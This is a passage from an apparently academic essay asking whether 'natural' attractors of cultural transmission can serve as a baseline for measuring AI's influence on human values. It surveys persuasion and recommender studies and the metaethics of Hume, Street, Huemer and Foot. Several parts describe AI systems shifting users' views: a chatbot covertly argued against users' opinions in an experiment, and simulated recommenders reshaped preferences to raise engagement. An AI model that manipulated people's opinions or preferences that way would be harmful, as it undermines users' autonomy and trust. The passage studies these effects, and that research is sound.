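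The people treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it consists partly of their own beliefs. Each time a piece of evidence passes from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by (N − 1)uv. With 100 people, u = 0.1 and v = 0.05, this factor is about 0.5, so the repeated evidence fades. If v is 0.2, the factor is about 2, and the repeated evidence doubles in weight each time until it outweighs all new observations. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if the factor is below 1 and has no chance of doing so if it is above 1. It seems easy for the factor to exceed 1 with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give a source less weight as the group behind it grows.

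The mechanism resembles the one in Navarro and colleagues' example, in which jurors each count the same trial twice. Unlike in the chain, the AI in this loop has no leaning of its own, and the group becomes certain of whatever view its early evidence happened to favour. An investigator who looked only for bias in the AI would miss the problem. But questions about values may have no true answer, so the model applies to them only by analogy.

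The evidence that this is already happening is mixed. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with copies of a small language model, and the copies converged on an extreme opinion on all four topics. This could reflect the model's own attractors rather than how people would behave. They also analysed about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. Over a year, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less diverse among GPT-4 users but more diverse among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend in diversity turned downwards at each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. These data record what people wrote to a chatbot, which may not be what they believed.

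### Small and fading effects

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, a single open conversation about the policy moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

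The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to raise the policy. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to prompt talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 for users who did have such a conversation. The chatbot's mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Users of the stealth chatbot were slightly more likely than others to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it.

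These results are a strong reason to doubt that a company could covertly move opinion far through ordinary chats. They tell us less about editing, because a chatbot has to wait for a topic to come up, while a writing assistant can act whenever somebody writes about it. It is also unclear how often AI carries a norm from one person to another. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults report using AI daily. But Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Neither figure measures the share of transmissions that go through AI, so the 10% in the example could be far too high or too low.

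Many effects also fade. Velez and colleagues include a side test in which they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. Its effect appears here with others for which researchers have later measurements:

| Source | What changed | Later measurement | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | political opinions | after one month | 36% to 42% |
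| Velez and colleagues, side test | opinion of social media | after three weeks | 60% |
| Teng and colleagues | judgments of particular acts | after two weeks | all of it |
| Rahman and colleagues | priorities among values | at the next task | none detectable |
| Yakura and colleagues, science podcasts | use of "delve" | by early 2026 | none; use 15% below expected level |

The shift in general values disappeared fastest, and the only effect that did not shrink concerned acts that participants had discussed with the chatbot. There is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions for weeks, but little evidence that it lastingly changes what they care about. A single conversation, though, is a weak test of what years of daily use might do.

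When a word spread by AI fades, people aren't necessarily returning to a human attractor. Use of "delve" fell below the level Yakura and colleagues would have expected without ChatGPT, so people were not simply going back to old habits. The fall came as the public learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI, and as newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common.

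People may also reshape what AI gives them before they pass it on. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans, yet their writing still moved towards American styles. In the chain, reshaping means that learners apply their usual tendencies to the AI's version of the norm:

| Human probabilities (to strict, to lenient) | Strict share without AI | With AI | With AI, if people reshape its output |
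|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| 0.01, 0.03 | 25% | 51% | 49% |
| 0.001, 0.003 | 25% | 71% | 70% |

Reshaping undoes much of the AI's effect in the first community, but very little in the other two. People who hardly reshape what they hear from each other will hardly reshape what they hear from AI either, unless they are more suspicious of AI than of each other.

AI may strengthen a bias that people already have. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy. Those who judged alone started with a slight bias, which faded with practice. Others saw the answers of an AI with a similar but stronger bias. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their bias increased. These were quick judgments about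 faces, and people may defend a moral conviction more firmly.

### Telling a lasting shift from a passing one

One useful test would start some chains with norms that AI had edited and others with norms from people, and then let only people continue them. If human attraction is strong, the two sets of chains should soon converge. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) uses a similar design, comparing the last generation of chains that began with AI against chains that were human throughout. Its participants were solving problems, though, so they had a reason to keep any strategy that scored well, while people passing on norms have no score to guide them. A test with norms would also need longer chains than most studies have used so far, or a measure of how often people change the norm in each direction.

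Researchers could also push people towards and away from a suspected attractor. Suppose human transmission leads to 25% strict. A group that AI has moved from 25% to 45% should drift back, while a group moved from 5% to 25% should stay there. If people were just forgetting what the AI told them, both groups would return to where they started.

The most direct test would be to withdraw AI from a community that has used it for some time. A faster return to the community's earlier norms would suggest stronger human attraction. If the community never returned, either it had more than one stable norm to begin with or its members had learned from AI to transform norms differently. To tell which, researchers could give members an unfamiliar norm and compare how they changed it with how people who had never used AI changed it. Researchers would need to record wording, opinions and values separately,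 since a community might drop the words it had picked up from a model within a year but keep the opinions that came with them.

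## Whether natural attractors can be singled out and measured

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can show that AI affects how people change a norm as they pass it on, but it can't show which group is behaving naturally. People without AI are still influenced by schools, laws, markets and smartphones, which also affect the norms they pass on. Anyone who treats this group's norms as the natural standard has to explain why that standard should include these influences but exclude AI.

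This difficulty follows from attraction theory itself. Factors of attraction include the environment as well as the mind, so a norm has an attractor only under particular conditions, and AI is now one of those conditions. Similarly, water's boiling point depends on air pressure. Chemists quote it at a standard pressure, and it hardly matters that they chose this standard by convention. A standard for values needs a better reason than convention, because people would use it to decide which changes count as interference.

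### How attractors change over time

Heintz, in *Cognitive History and Cultural Epidemiology*, argues that attractors vary historically. In an example from Sperber, a careless storyteller has the hunters cut Little Red Riding Hood out of the wolf's belly but forgets her grandmother. Sperber expects that listeners will tend to have the hunters rescue the grandmother too when they retell the story. Heintz suggests that this is because the hunters seem kind, and kind people wouldn't leave her there. But teenagers who enjoy making fun of grandmothers may well keep the careless version because it makes a good joke. Both audiences use the same human ability to work out what the hunters intend, yet they prefer different endings.

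Heintz (2018), in *Cultural Attraction Theory*, lists other conditions that can move an attractor, including the means of communication, rules about who may address whom, and access to resources. The examples include search engines, which influence whose documents people read. Upbringing matters too, because culture affects how people learn as well as what they know. An investigator therefore can't exclude the effects of history by considering only psychological causes. Heintz imagines a cook who learns an oversalted recipe for boeuf bourguignon and makes a less salty stew. The cause of the change is psychological, but the cook shares that taste with the local community and not necessarily with everyone.

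Heintz points out that attraction theorists have mostly studied psychological factors that don't change. This may have made attractors in general look more permanent than they are. To call an attractor natural, an investigator must choose a reference environment, and there are four main candidates.

### The world just before widespread AI

One option is to use the conditions of a particular year, such as 2021, which really existed and about which researchers recorded a good deal. The World Values Survey, for example, has data from dozens of countries up to 2022. But surveys don't show how people changed a value when they taught it to others. Transmission experiments do, but the older ones covered few norms and few countries, and researchers can't run new ones under 2021 conditions. They could recruit people who have never used AI, but such people are increasingly rare, and they still read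 and hear things that AI helped to write.

On this definition, the natural values are those towards which transmission was leading in 2021. That would include any effect of social media feeds, which already used machine learning to decide what people saw. An earlier date would exclude the feeds but keep television, and a still earlier one would exclude both. The choice of date could make a large difference. For example, American opinion on same-sex relations changed greatly between 1990 and 2018. If the rates at which people changed their minds also differed between those two years, baselines from 1990 and 2018 would give different natural values.

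### The present without AI

Another option is to ask what people would value today if AI had not spread but everything else had happened as it did. This is probably closest to what people mean when they say that AI has influenced someone. It is also the only option for which researchers have built a working measure, although they built it for recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts a user sees.

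In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before its release. They compared these changes with "natural preference shifts", which would ideally be the changes in a user who could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Since no such user exists, they approximated the natural shifts with a recommender that shows items at random.

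They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u, and the item she picks as another list, x. Her engagement with the item is the product x·u, which is high when the item suits her preferences. The distance between the two courses of change is

D = sum over t of (x·u under the tested recommender − x·u under natural shifts),

averaged over many users. Both terms use the items that users picked under the tested recommender. D is therefore large when people enjoy those items only because the recommender has changed what they like. Carroll and colleagues report the two terms for several recommenders, and subtracting one from the other gives D:

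| What the recommender maximises | Engagement with actual preferences | Engagement with natural preferences | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The second recommender got the most engagement, but its users would on average have disliked the same items if their preferences had developed naturally. The penalty cut engagement by about 30% and D by more than 90%.

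These users were simulated, so the researchers knew their true preferences. With real people, they would have to infer preferences from choices. When they trained a model to do this, it still ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly understated the differences between them. Without the penalty, it estimated D at 3.53 instead of 8.58, and with the penalty, it estimated D at 1.54 instead of 0.71. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulating users would be advantageous, and that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

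A more basic problem is that a random feed also influences people. In the simulation, it made users' preferences drift away from the region the other recommenders pushed them towards. The measure therefore defines a reaction to a random feed as natural, though hardly anyone normally sees such a feed.

Carroll and a partly different team later generalised the idea in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They define an AI system as influencing someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have had the system done nothing, though they concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. They also show that natural preferences can be a bad target even when they are known. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but won't pursue it without encouragement, and he would hate the life if he tried it. A system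 that serves the preferences he would naturally have will keep encouraging him, which will make him miserable and change his preferences. Using natural preferences was meant to avoid rewarding such influence. Designers could instead forbid the system to change how preferences would naturally develop, but in most of the paper's examples it would then have to do nothing.

The paper suggests that the same framework could describe the changing values of a whole society, as a baseline for collective values would need to. *Constructive Alignment*, which builds on it, limits how far and how fast an AI system may move people's preferences from those they would have under a baseline policy. It leaves the choice of baseline open. For an AI tutor, for example, the right comparison might be a human tutor rather than no tutor. The paper also warns that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where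 people's preferences already involve addiction or discrimination.

Related work shows how hard it is to observe what people would be like today without AI. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who use a platform less to control how far their opinions drift. If real users do this, those who avoid AI are a self-selected group and a poor guide to what everyone else would be like without it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform changed users' behaviour. The recommender learned from that behaviour, and engagement still differed after the campaign ended. Researchers who took AI away for a month and then gave it back might similarly alter the system they were studying. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that studies of real users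 tend to be short, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold outside them.

Even with perfect data, somebody would have to decide what takes AI's place in the comparison. A teenager who can't ask a chatbot about a moral problem might ask a friend, a priest, a search engine or nobody, and each could lead to different values. The comparison also becomes more speculative with time. We can reasonably guess what this year would have been like without AI, but by 2060 AI may have affected jobs, laws and families so much that nobody could reconstruct the alternative.

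### Ancestral conditions

A third option is the small foraging groups in which human minds evolved. If Morin is right that shared psychology has the most influence when each person teaches only a few others, its effects should have been especially clear in them. These groups also predate writing, states and mass media, so nobody has to decide which of these to exclude.

But we have almost nothing to observe. Bones and tools reveal little about what prehistoric people thought of lying. The foragers anthropologists have studied have long histories, and many had met missionaries or officials before an ethnographer arrived. Singh's thought experiment about people who start without any culture helps us imagine such conditions but provides no evidence about them.

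On this definition, natural values are those that would spread among a few dozen people who know each other well. We might learn something from them about sharing food, but we would learn little about online privacy or what people owe strangers on another continent.

Our ancestors also lived in many habitats over a very long time, so they probably had several sets of attractors. Heintz describes what the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby call "evoked culture", in which the same evolved minds produce different customs in different surroundings. For example, people dress lightly in hot places and warmly in cold ones. Norms about property or hospitality may have varied in the same way. Someone would still have to pick one set of attractors or find what the sets had in common.

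### What stays fixed in every environment

The fourth option is to count as natural only what is common to all environments. This avoids having to choose a date, a habitat or a substitute for AI. But what most humans share might be only a statistical summary, with no special standing. Philosophers have debated this under the heading of human nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* points out that much depends on what that term is meant to refer to.

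The philosopher David Hull argued that variation is essential to a biological species, so no fixed set of traits is likely to characterise human beings. If everyone alive shares some trait, that is largely an accident of evolution. He concludes in *On Human Nature* that basing ethics on human nature means basing it on "historical happenstance".

Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, agrees that no set of traits defines a human being but defends a weaker notion. He defines human nature as the traits that most people have because of how the species evolved, such as walking on two legs or being startled by an unexpected noise. Because this definition specifies a cause, a trait can be common without being part of human nature. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, for example, but they learn this from experience. Attraction theorists similarly require independent evidence of a cause.

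Another philosopher, Tim Lewens, objected that it is arbitrary to count only traits that most people share and leave out those typical of one sex. Machery replied that including the traits of one sex would also require including those of regional populations and even families, which would make the notion too broad to be useful. Machery also limits human nature to traits that biological evolution explains, which excludes knowledge of the rules of football. The defence of this limit is that the behavioural sciences need such a distinction. That may be a good reason for scientists to use the concept, but it doesn't make the concept a standard for values. Machery says that human nature in this sense is neither normative nor permanent.

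Machery's requirement about causes would probably exclude most norms. A tendency to hear a bare "don't" as a rule might count as part of human nature if it evolved. The islanders' rule against eating purple berries would not count, because it also depends on what their parents happened to warn them about. An investigator who followed Machery could end up with a list of tendencies that affect values, but few or no values.

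Looking for what all environments have in common also leaves very little. Suppose one society has the original switching rates for the norm about lying, 0.1 towards strict and 0.3 towards lenient, and another has the reverse. The strict share settles at 25% in the first society and 75% in the second. The two have in common only that people switch in both directions, so both norms survive. If a third society punished leniency with death, as the Qing dynasty punished men who refused its haircut, the survival of both norms would no longer be common to all three. Adding an environment can only shorten the list of common features. An investigator could exclude societies that use violence, but that would mean choosing a reference environment again.

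AI creates a further problem. If environments with AI count, any value that AI can change is not fixed in every environment and therefore isn't natural. The standard could then never show that AI had moved people away from a natural value. If environments with AI don't count, the investigator has assumed that AI is unnatural.

The values left after all this, such as a general approval of helping relatives and returning favours, may be shared by people everywhere, but how to rank them remains open. They also need not come from the mind, since some features of the environment are the same everywhere. Heintz gives the example of wind, which has influenced every sailing tradition. Of the four options, this one requires the fewest arbitrary choices but gives the least guidance.

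Instead of choosing one environment, researchers could measure how the attractor for a norm changes with conditions, and treat the whole pattern as a fact about human beings. This extends a proposal by Ramsey (2012), who accepts Lewens's criticisms of Machery in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement* but proposes that human nature lies in how traits cluster across human life histories, which can include variation as well as what people share. The pattern wouldn't identify which conditions are the natural ones, but researchers could measure at least part of it.

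### Measuring one norm

A study might start with the norm about white lies. In each of several societies, researchers would give parents a short letter in which another parent advises a child. Half of the letters would permit white lies and half would forbid them. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant to write a letter of advice to a child either alone or with an AI assistant. Coders who don't know which group a letter came from would judge whether it permits white lies. The researchers would pass the letters on to new participants, who would write their own, and repeat this for several steps.

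The first step already gives an estimate of how often people switch in each direction, and these two rates determine where the norm would settle. The later steps check whether the rates stay the same along the chain, as that calculation assumes. The table shows what researchers might find with 1,000 people for each type of starting letter in each group. The switching rates are invented, but the 95% margins of error follow from them:

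| | Switching rates (to strict, to lenient) | Long-run strict share |
|---|---|---|
| Society A, alone | 0.10, 0.30 | 25% ± 4 |
| Society A, with AI | 0.14, 0.26 | 35% ± 4 |
| Society B, alone | 0.01, 0.03 | 25% ± 13 |
| Society B, with AI | 0.014, 0.026 | 35% ± 15 |

AI raises the long-run share by ten points in both societies, but the study detects this only in society A, where the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. In society B the margin is about 20 points because people rarely change the norm. Among those writing alone, only about ten switch to strict and thirty to lenient, so chance has a large effect. The researchers would need almost twelve times as many people in society B to match the precision in society A. This imprecision matters because a little AI can move a norm furthest in communities that rarely change their norms.

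Coding mistakes matter for the same reason. If coders misread 2% of the new letters, the estimate for people writing alone would rise from 25% to 27% in society A and from 25% to 38% in society B. The rise would be larger in society B because about half of the apparent switches there would be coding errors. The apparent effect of AI in society B would fall by about half. Researchers could reduce these errors by asking participants which norm they meant to teach.

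If people writing alone switched at similar rates in every society, this would be some evidence of a shared human tendency, though the study would compare only six societies, however many people took part in each. If the rates differed, the norm would have no single attractor. Either way, the study could detect AI's influence. Random assignment makes the two groups within each society alike, on average, in upbringing, language, law and past use of AI, so none of these can explain a consistent difference between them. The group without AI serves only as a comparison, so the researchers don't need to call it natural or know whether 25% or 35% is the better outcome.

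This design measures only what the assistant adds during the task. If years of using AI have already changed how people write on their own, both groups will show the change and the comparison will miss it. To detect such changes, researchers could repeat the study every year with the same letters, in places where people use AI heavily and in places where they still rarely do. If people writing alone changed their habits only where AI use was heavy, AI would be a likely cause, although the places would differ in other ways too. The researchers should also keep using the original version of the assistant alongside newer ones, to separate changes in people from changes in the software. The first year's switching rates would give them a baseline for judging later changes, though not a natural one, and nobody has such a baseline for 2021.

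## Whether being an attractor gives a value moral authority

Suppose researchers solved these measurement problems and found that people everywhere, with or without AI, turn a strict norm about lying into a lenient one three times as often as the reverse. Permitting white lies would then be the natural norm in the baseline proposal's sense. A woman who thinks all lying is wrong could accept all the study's findings and still ask why they should change her mind.

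Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what would follow if evolution had shaped our moral feelings. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, distinguishes optimists, who think an evolutionary account can vindicate moral claims or practices, from pessimists, who think it undermines them. The baseline proposal requires this kind of optimism about cultural transmission. Its defenders could look for support in human feeling, moral truth, human flourishing or political legitimacy.

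### Shared feelings

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that people tell virtue from vice by feeling rather than by reasoning. If Hume was right, nothing beyond human feeling can make a value right or wrong, and the feelings that nearly everyone shares seem to be the best available basis for judging values. A sentimentalist, as philosophers call someone with this view, could tell the woman that human feeling is mostly against her and that she has nothing else to appeal to.

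Nichols's book *Sentimental Rules* (2004) is a modern version of this view. As Levy describes it, a moral judgment combines an emotional response with a set of rules about which acts are wrong. Tax evasion breaks a rule but arouses little emotion, so people don't feel it is especially wrong. Nichols relies on experiments in which even young children distinguish rules that depend on authority from rules that don't. They accept that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but deny that permission could make it fine to hurt someone.

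However, Nichols doesn't conclude that shared emotions give morality any objective standing. That would require showing that human emotions are the right ones to have, which Nichols thinks nobody can do. According to a summary from IEET, an institute for technology ethics, there is no principled reason why all rational creatures should react to suffering with distress and concern as humans do. According to the same summary, people treat rules backed by disgust somewhat like moral rules, so if shared emotion were enough for moral authority, some table manners would have it too.

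Hume also raised a well-known difficulty for such arguments. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. "People tend to end up permitting white lies, so white lies are permissible" is an inference of this sort. A sentimentalist could reply that facts about feelings become relevant once we care about what people feel. That is true, but the woman who opposes lying has feelings too, and she needs a reason to give them less weight than the feelings other people would have after many rounds of retelling.

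Hume thought people should correct their initial feelings when judging character. People may feel more warmly towards their own diligent servant than towards the long-dead Roman statesman Marcus Brutus, but they don't conclude that the servant is the better man. They allow for their own position by taking what Hume called a general point of view, from which they consider how a person's character affects those around him. This correction can oppose a shared tendency, such as the partiality of moral parochialism, the habit of judging distant wrongs less harshly. Hume also refused to count celibacy, fasting and penance as virtues because he thought they served no purpose, although Christians had admired them for centuries.

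Levy defends human emotions differently, arguing that torturing a puppy would be bad even if people had never come to feel repugnance at harm, because it would still hurt the puppy. Repugnance is therefore the right emotion to have, since it makes people sensitive to something real. This is a plausible defence of one emotion, but it depends on what the emotion responds to, not on how many people share it. It would not extend to a general readiness to hear "don't" as a rule.

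Levy also suggests that an act may be wrong if it has properties that typically produce a certain response in observers under ideal conditions. Ordinary transmission is far from ideal, because people forget things, shorten what they heard and pass on rules without the reasons for them. Anyone who defines ideal conditions to exclude all this is no longer relying on attractors.

A sentimentalist need not give up on moral authority altogether. Julian (2017), in *Objectivity and Intersubjectivity in Moral Philosophy*, argues that morality depends on what holds between people, and that this doesn't make it less respectable. But people can reach a shared norm by giving each other reasons, or they can drift into it because each of them drops a detail when passing it on. Giving reasons seems a much better source of authority, and attraction theory mostly describes drift.

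### Agreement as evidence of truth

Moral realists believe that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For them, shared values could be evidence of such truths, much as the agreement of several witnesses is evidence about a crime. Huemer (2016) uses this idea to argue for realism in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. Over the centuries, societies have moved towards broadly liberal values: the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to needless violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, about half of all countries have become democracies, and adultery, which several religious traditions once made punishable by death, is now grounds for divorce.

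Huemer compares this to the way societies with different creation myths came to agree about the age of the Earth. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their contemporaries and notice some of their society's moral errors. They persuade others, and the next generation of reformers can start from there. The English philosopher John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, they could more easily see that they should tolerate atheists too.

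This argument helps the baseline proposal less than it seems to. Huemer thinks the trend is good evidence of moral truth because liberal values oppose the biases that genes and cultures tend to produce, such as the belief that one's own group is superior and may take its neighbours' land. If attraction theorists showed that ordinary habits of mind pull people towards liberal values, they would provide the kind of explanation that Huemer says sceptics lack. The trend would then be much weaker evidence.

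A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a practice is as likely to be right as wrong, and that each of ten societies approves of it with probability 0.6 if it is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. (These numbers are invented.) If the societies judge independently, each approval multiplies the odds that the practice is right by 1.5, and ten approvals multiply them by about 58. Now allow for some chance that all ten share a bias that would make them approve in either case:

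| Chance of a shared bias | Probability that the practice is right, if all ten approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 10% | 51% |

When ten societies all approve of a practice, even a small chance that they share a bias removes most of the evidence that the practice is right. Ten independent societies would all approve only 0.6% of the time even if it were right, so a shared bias soon becomes the more likely explanation for their agreement. Showing that a value is an attractor set by shared cognition amounts to showing that the societies did not judge independently.

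Shared cognition is not always a reason for distrust. People everywhere see with similar eyes, and we still trust our eyes when we see a tree, because we have good reason to think that eyes respond to trees. The baseline's defenders need a similar reason to think that shared moral tendencies respond to moral truths.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that moral realists can't satisfactorily explain how natural selection's strong influence on what people value relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, people are like a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides determine the course. They might arrive, but only by luck. If the two are related, perhaps because ancestors who grasped moral truths survived better, realists are making a scientific claim that competes with a simpler explanation. Parents who felt that they should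 protect their children left more descendants whether or not the feeling was correct, just as a reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface is useful without being true or false.

One reply is that people can correct evolution's influence by reasoning. Street answers that people can test their moral judgments only against other moral judgments. If evolution distorted all of them, the judgments people used to make corrections would be distorted too.

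Street adds that the same dilemma could arise for any cause of moral judgments if its influence is extensive and the best explanation of it doesn't involve moral truths. Factors of attraction often seem to meet the second condition. For example, the biases that turned advice about purple berries into rules had nothing to do with whether eating the berries is wrong. It is less certain that attraction's influence is extensive, because selection, law and argument also influence values. If its influence is only modest, a realist could correct for it as a local distortion, but this would hardly be a reason to defer to it.

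Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, challenges Street's dilemma by arguing that realists can accept its first half if a given moral claim is true and its second half if the claim is false, so evolution adds nothing to their existing worries. A course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out another common objection, that Street's argument would also undermine objective reasons for *belief*, which seems absurd. Street thinks the argument does extend that far. But even if these critics are right, they have shown only that moral knowledge can survive an evolutionary explanation, not that a tendency is more likely to be correct because everyone has it.

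Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, makes a similar argument against particular intuitions. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Early brain-imaging experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues suggested that the idea of pushing someone arouses more emotion. Singer explains that our ancestors could only kill at close quarters, by hitting or strangling, so humans evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence but not to killing someone by throwing a switch. He does not think it matters morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern of responses to such dilemmas in all 42 countries they compared. A defender of the baseline might interpret this as agreement about a moral principle, but Singer would attribute it to an emotional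 reaction that humans inherited from common ancestors.

Singer still trusts some intuitions, such as the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, because they seem to come from reason rather than from our evolutionary past. Street's point about contaminated tools makes it hard to be sure which intuitions come from reason, and Singer admits that it isn't easy to say what a rational basis for a moral judgment would be. Singer and Street disagree about how much the debunking argument undermines, but neither treats a judgment's universality as evidence that it is true.

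Huemer's trend also has explanations that don't involve moral truth. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the changes were not independent. Campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped, and independence movements copied one another. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together, after a war that had affected many of them. Societies also became richer and more connected, which gave them similar problems to solve. Many people recognised that slavery was morally questionable long before abolitionists succeeded, and the abolitionists' success depended partly on wage labour becoming a workable alternative. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, discusses the philosopher Nathan Cofnas's explanation, which attributes the trend partly to self-interest.

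Hopster's argument about independence is persuasive. Huemer also finds it difficult to name an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but the surveys show that support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens has fallen. The spread of liberal values is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though this doesn't show that they are wrong.

Hopster does allow for a better kind of agreement. People dislike inconsistency, so someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may change her mind when a friend asks what the difference is. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines a fundamental moral disagreement as one that would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the relevant facts. By the same standard, agreement means most when such people would reach it. Knowing that a value is an attractor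 doesn't tell us whether they would, because people can converge on a value without meeting any of these conditions.

### What makes a human life go well

A defender of natural values might drop the comparison with witnesses and start from biology. We call an oak with shallow roots defective, or a wolf that eats without joining the hunt, and we mean more than that they are unusual. Philippa Foot argues in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that judgments about human virtue have the same structure. Human beings depend on cooperation and trust, so a person who can't be trusted is defective much as the wolf is. This approach, called neo-Aristotelian naturalism, seems to offer the standard the baseline needs, one that comes from human nature.

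But the standard is not statistical. Michael Thompson, whose work Foot draws on, points out that a description of a form of life, such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying", can be true even though most mayflies die long before they breed. It describes how a mayfly's life is supposed to go, so counting mayflies could neither refute it nor make it true.

Foot adds that even a typical feature may not set a standard. Blue tits have a blue patch on the head, but a bird without one is not defective if the patch plays no part in its life. A feature sets a standard only if members of the species need it for something, such as feeding themselves or raising their young.

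An attractor is a pattern in how versions of a norm cluster, so it is much closer to a frequency count than to a judgment about what is good for people. If most chains of teaching end with people permitting white lies, this could be because trust among human beings requires some tact, or because permitting them is a common failing, like overeating when food is plentiful. The frequency would be the same in either case. Bloodletting shows that an attractor can be harmful, since unrelated peoples kept returning to the treatment even though it hurt them.

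The values people keep returning to may still be evidence of what human beings need, just as a naturalist learns about a species by watching its members. The frequency of norms about returning favours, for example, is probably evidence of some human need. But the investigator then has to show that people need the norm, and once she has, the fact that transmission favours it adds nothing. She must also explain why some needs count and others don't. Street imagines people who evolved more like lions, among whom males felt called upon to kill other males' offspring, and a description of their natural way of life might have to include this.

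Foot can answer that humans differ from lions in that acting for reasons is part of the human form of life. People can notice a tendency in themselves and ask whether to follow it. If this is right, the woman who examines the common acceptance of white lies and rejects it is not acting against her nature. She may have judged badly, but a critic would have to show this by discussing what lying does to people.

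### A standard that nobody designed

The argument from legitimacy concerns who should decide which values an AI system promotes, and it does not depend on attractors being good or true. If a company decides, it gains power over its users even if it chooses well. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, call this domination, meaning that one party can interfere in another's choices at will, as even a kind master can with a slave. An attractor emerges from countless small acts of teaching and retelling without anyone planning it, so relying on it might seem to leave nobody in charge of anyone else's values.

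This has some force against a company that wants to impose its own moral opinions. But a process can favour the powerful without anyone directing it. Huemer recalls that Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, and that the Book of Exodus exempted an owner from punishment for a beating if the slave got up after a day or two. These attitudes suited slave owners, and no central planner had to design them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes a human tendency to copy high-status people, which would give a ruling group extra influence over norms even if its members never tried to use it.

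Hopster makes the related point that attitudes to slavery, racism and sexism changed as excluded people gained a voice in moral discussion. If enslaved people can't teach free children or answer back to free adults, the norms that free people pass on will reflect only part of the population's experience. A baseline measured in such a society would still be shaped by domination, even though no single person designed it.

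An attractor may arise without anyone designing it, but using it as a standard is a deliberate choice. Someone has to choose the reference environment, decide what counts as one value and design the system that applies the result. If that system nudges people back towards the attractor, it interferes with their choices just as it would if its developer had invented the target.

People may also have good reasons to leave an attractor. Clark and Fessler (2015), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, note that most human societies have allowed and valued marriages between one man and several women. Wealth and inheritance could also explain this, so it doesn't prove that shared cognition makes the practice an attractor. But suppose it did, and a society gave up the practice after a long public debate in which women took a full part. That society would have moved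 away from a natural norm, and it's hard to see whom this would wrong. If an AI system then worked to bring the practice back because it was natural, members of that society could fairly complain of domination.

The remaining part of the argument is a concern about control. People have reason to object when a company or government can change their values at will, and attractors might help them notice that this is happening. But their objection would be just as good if their previous values had been unusual.

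### The dispute over disgust

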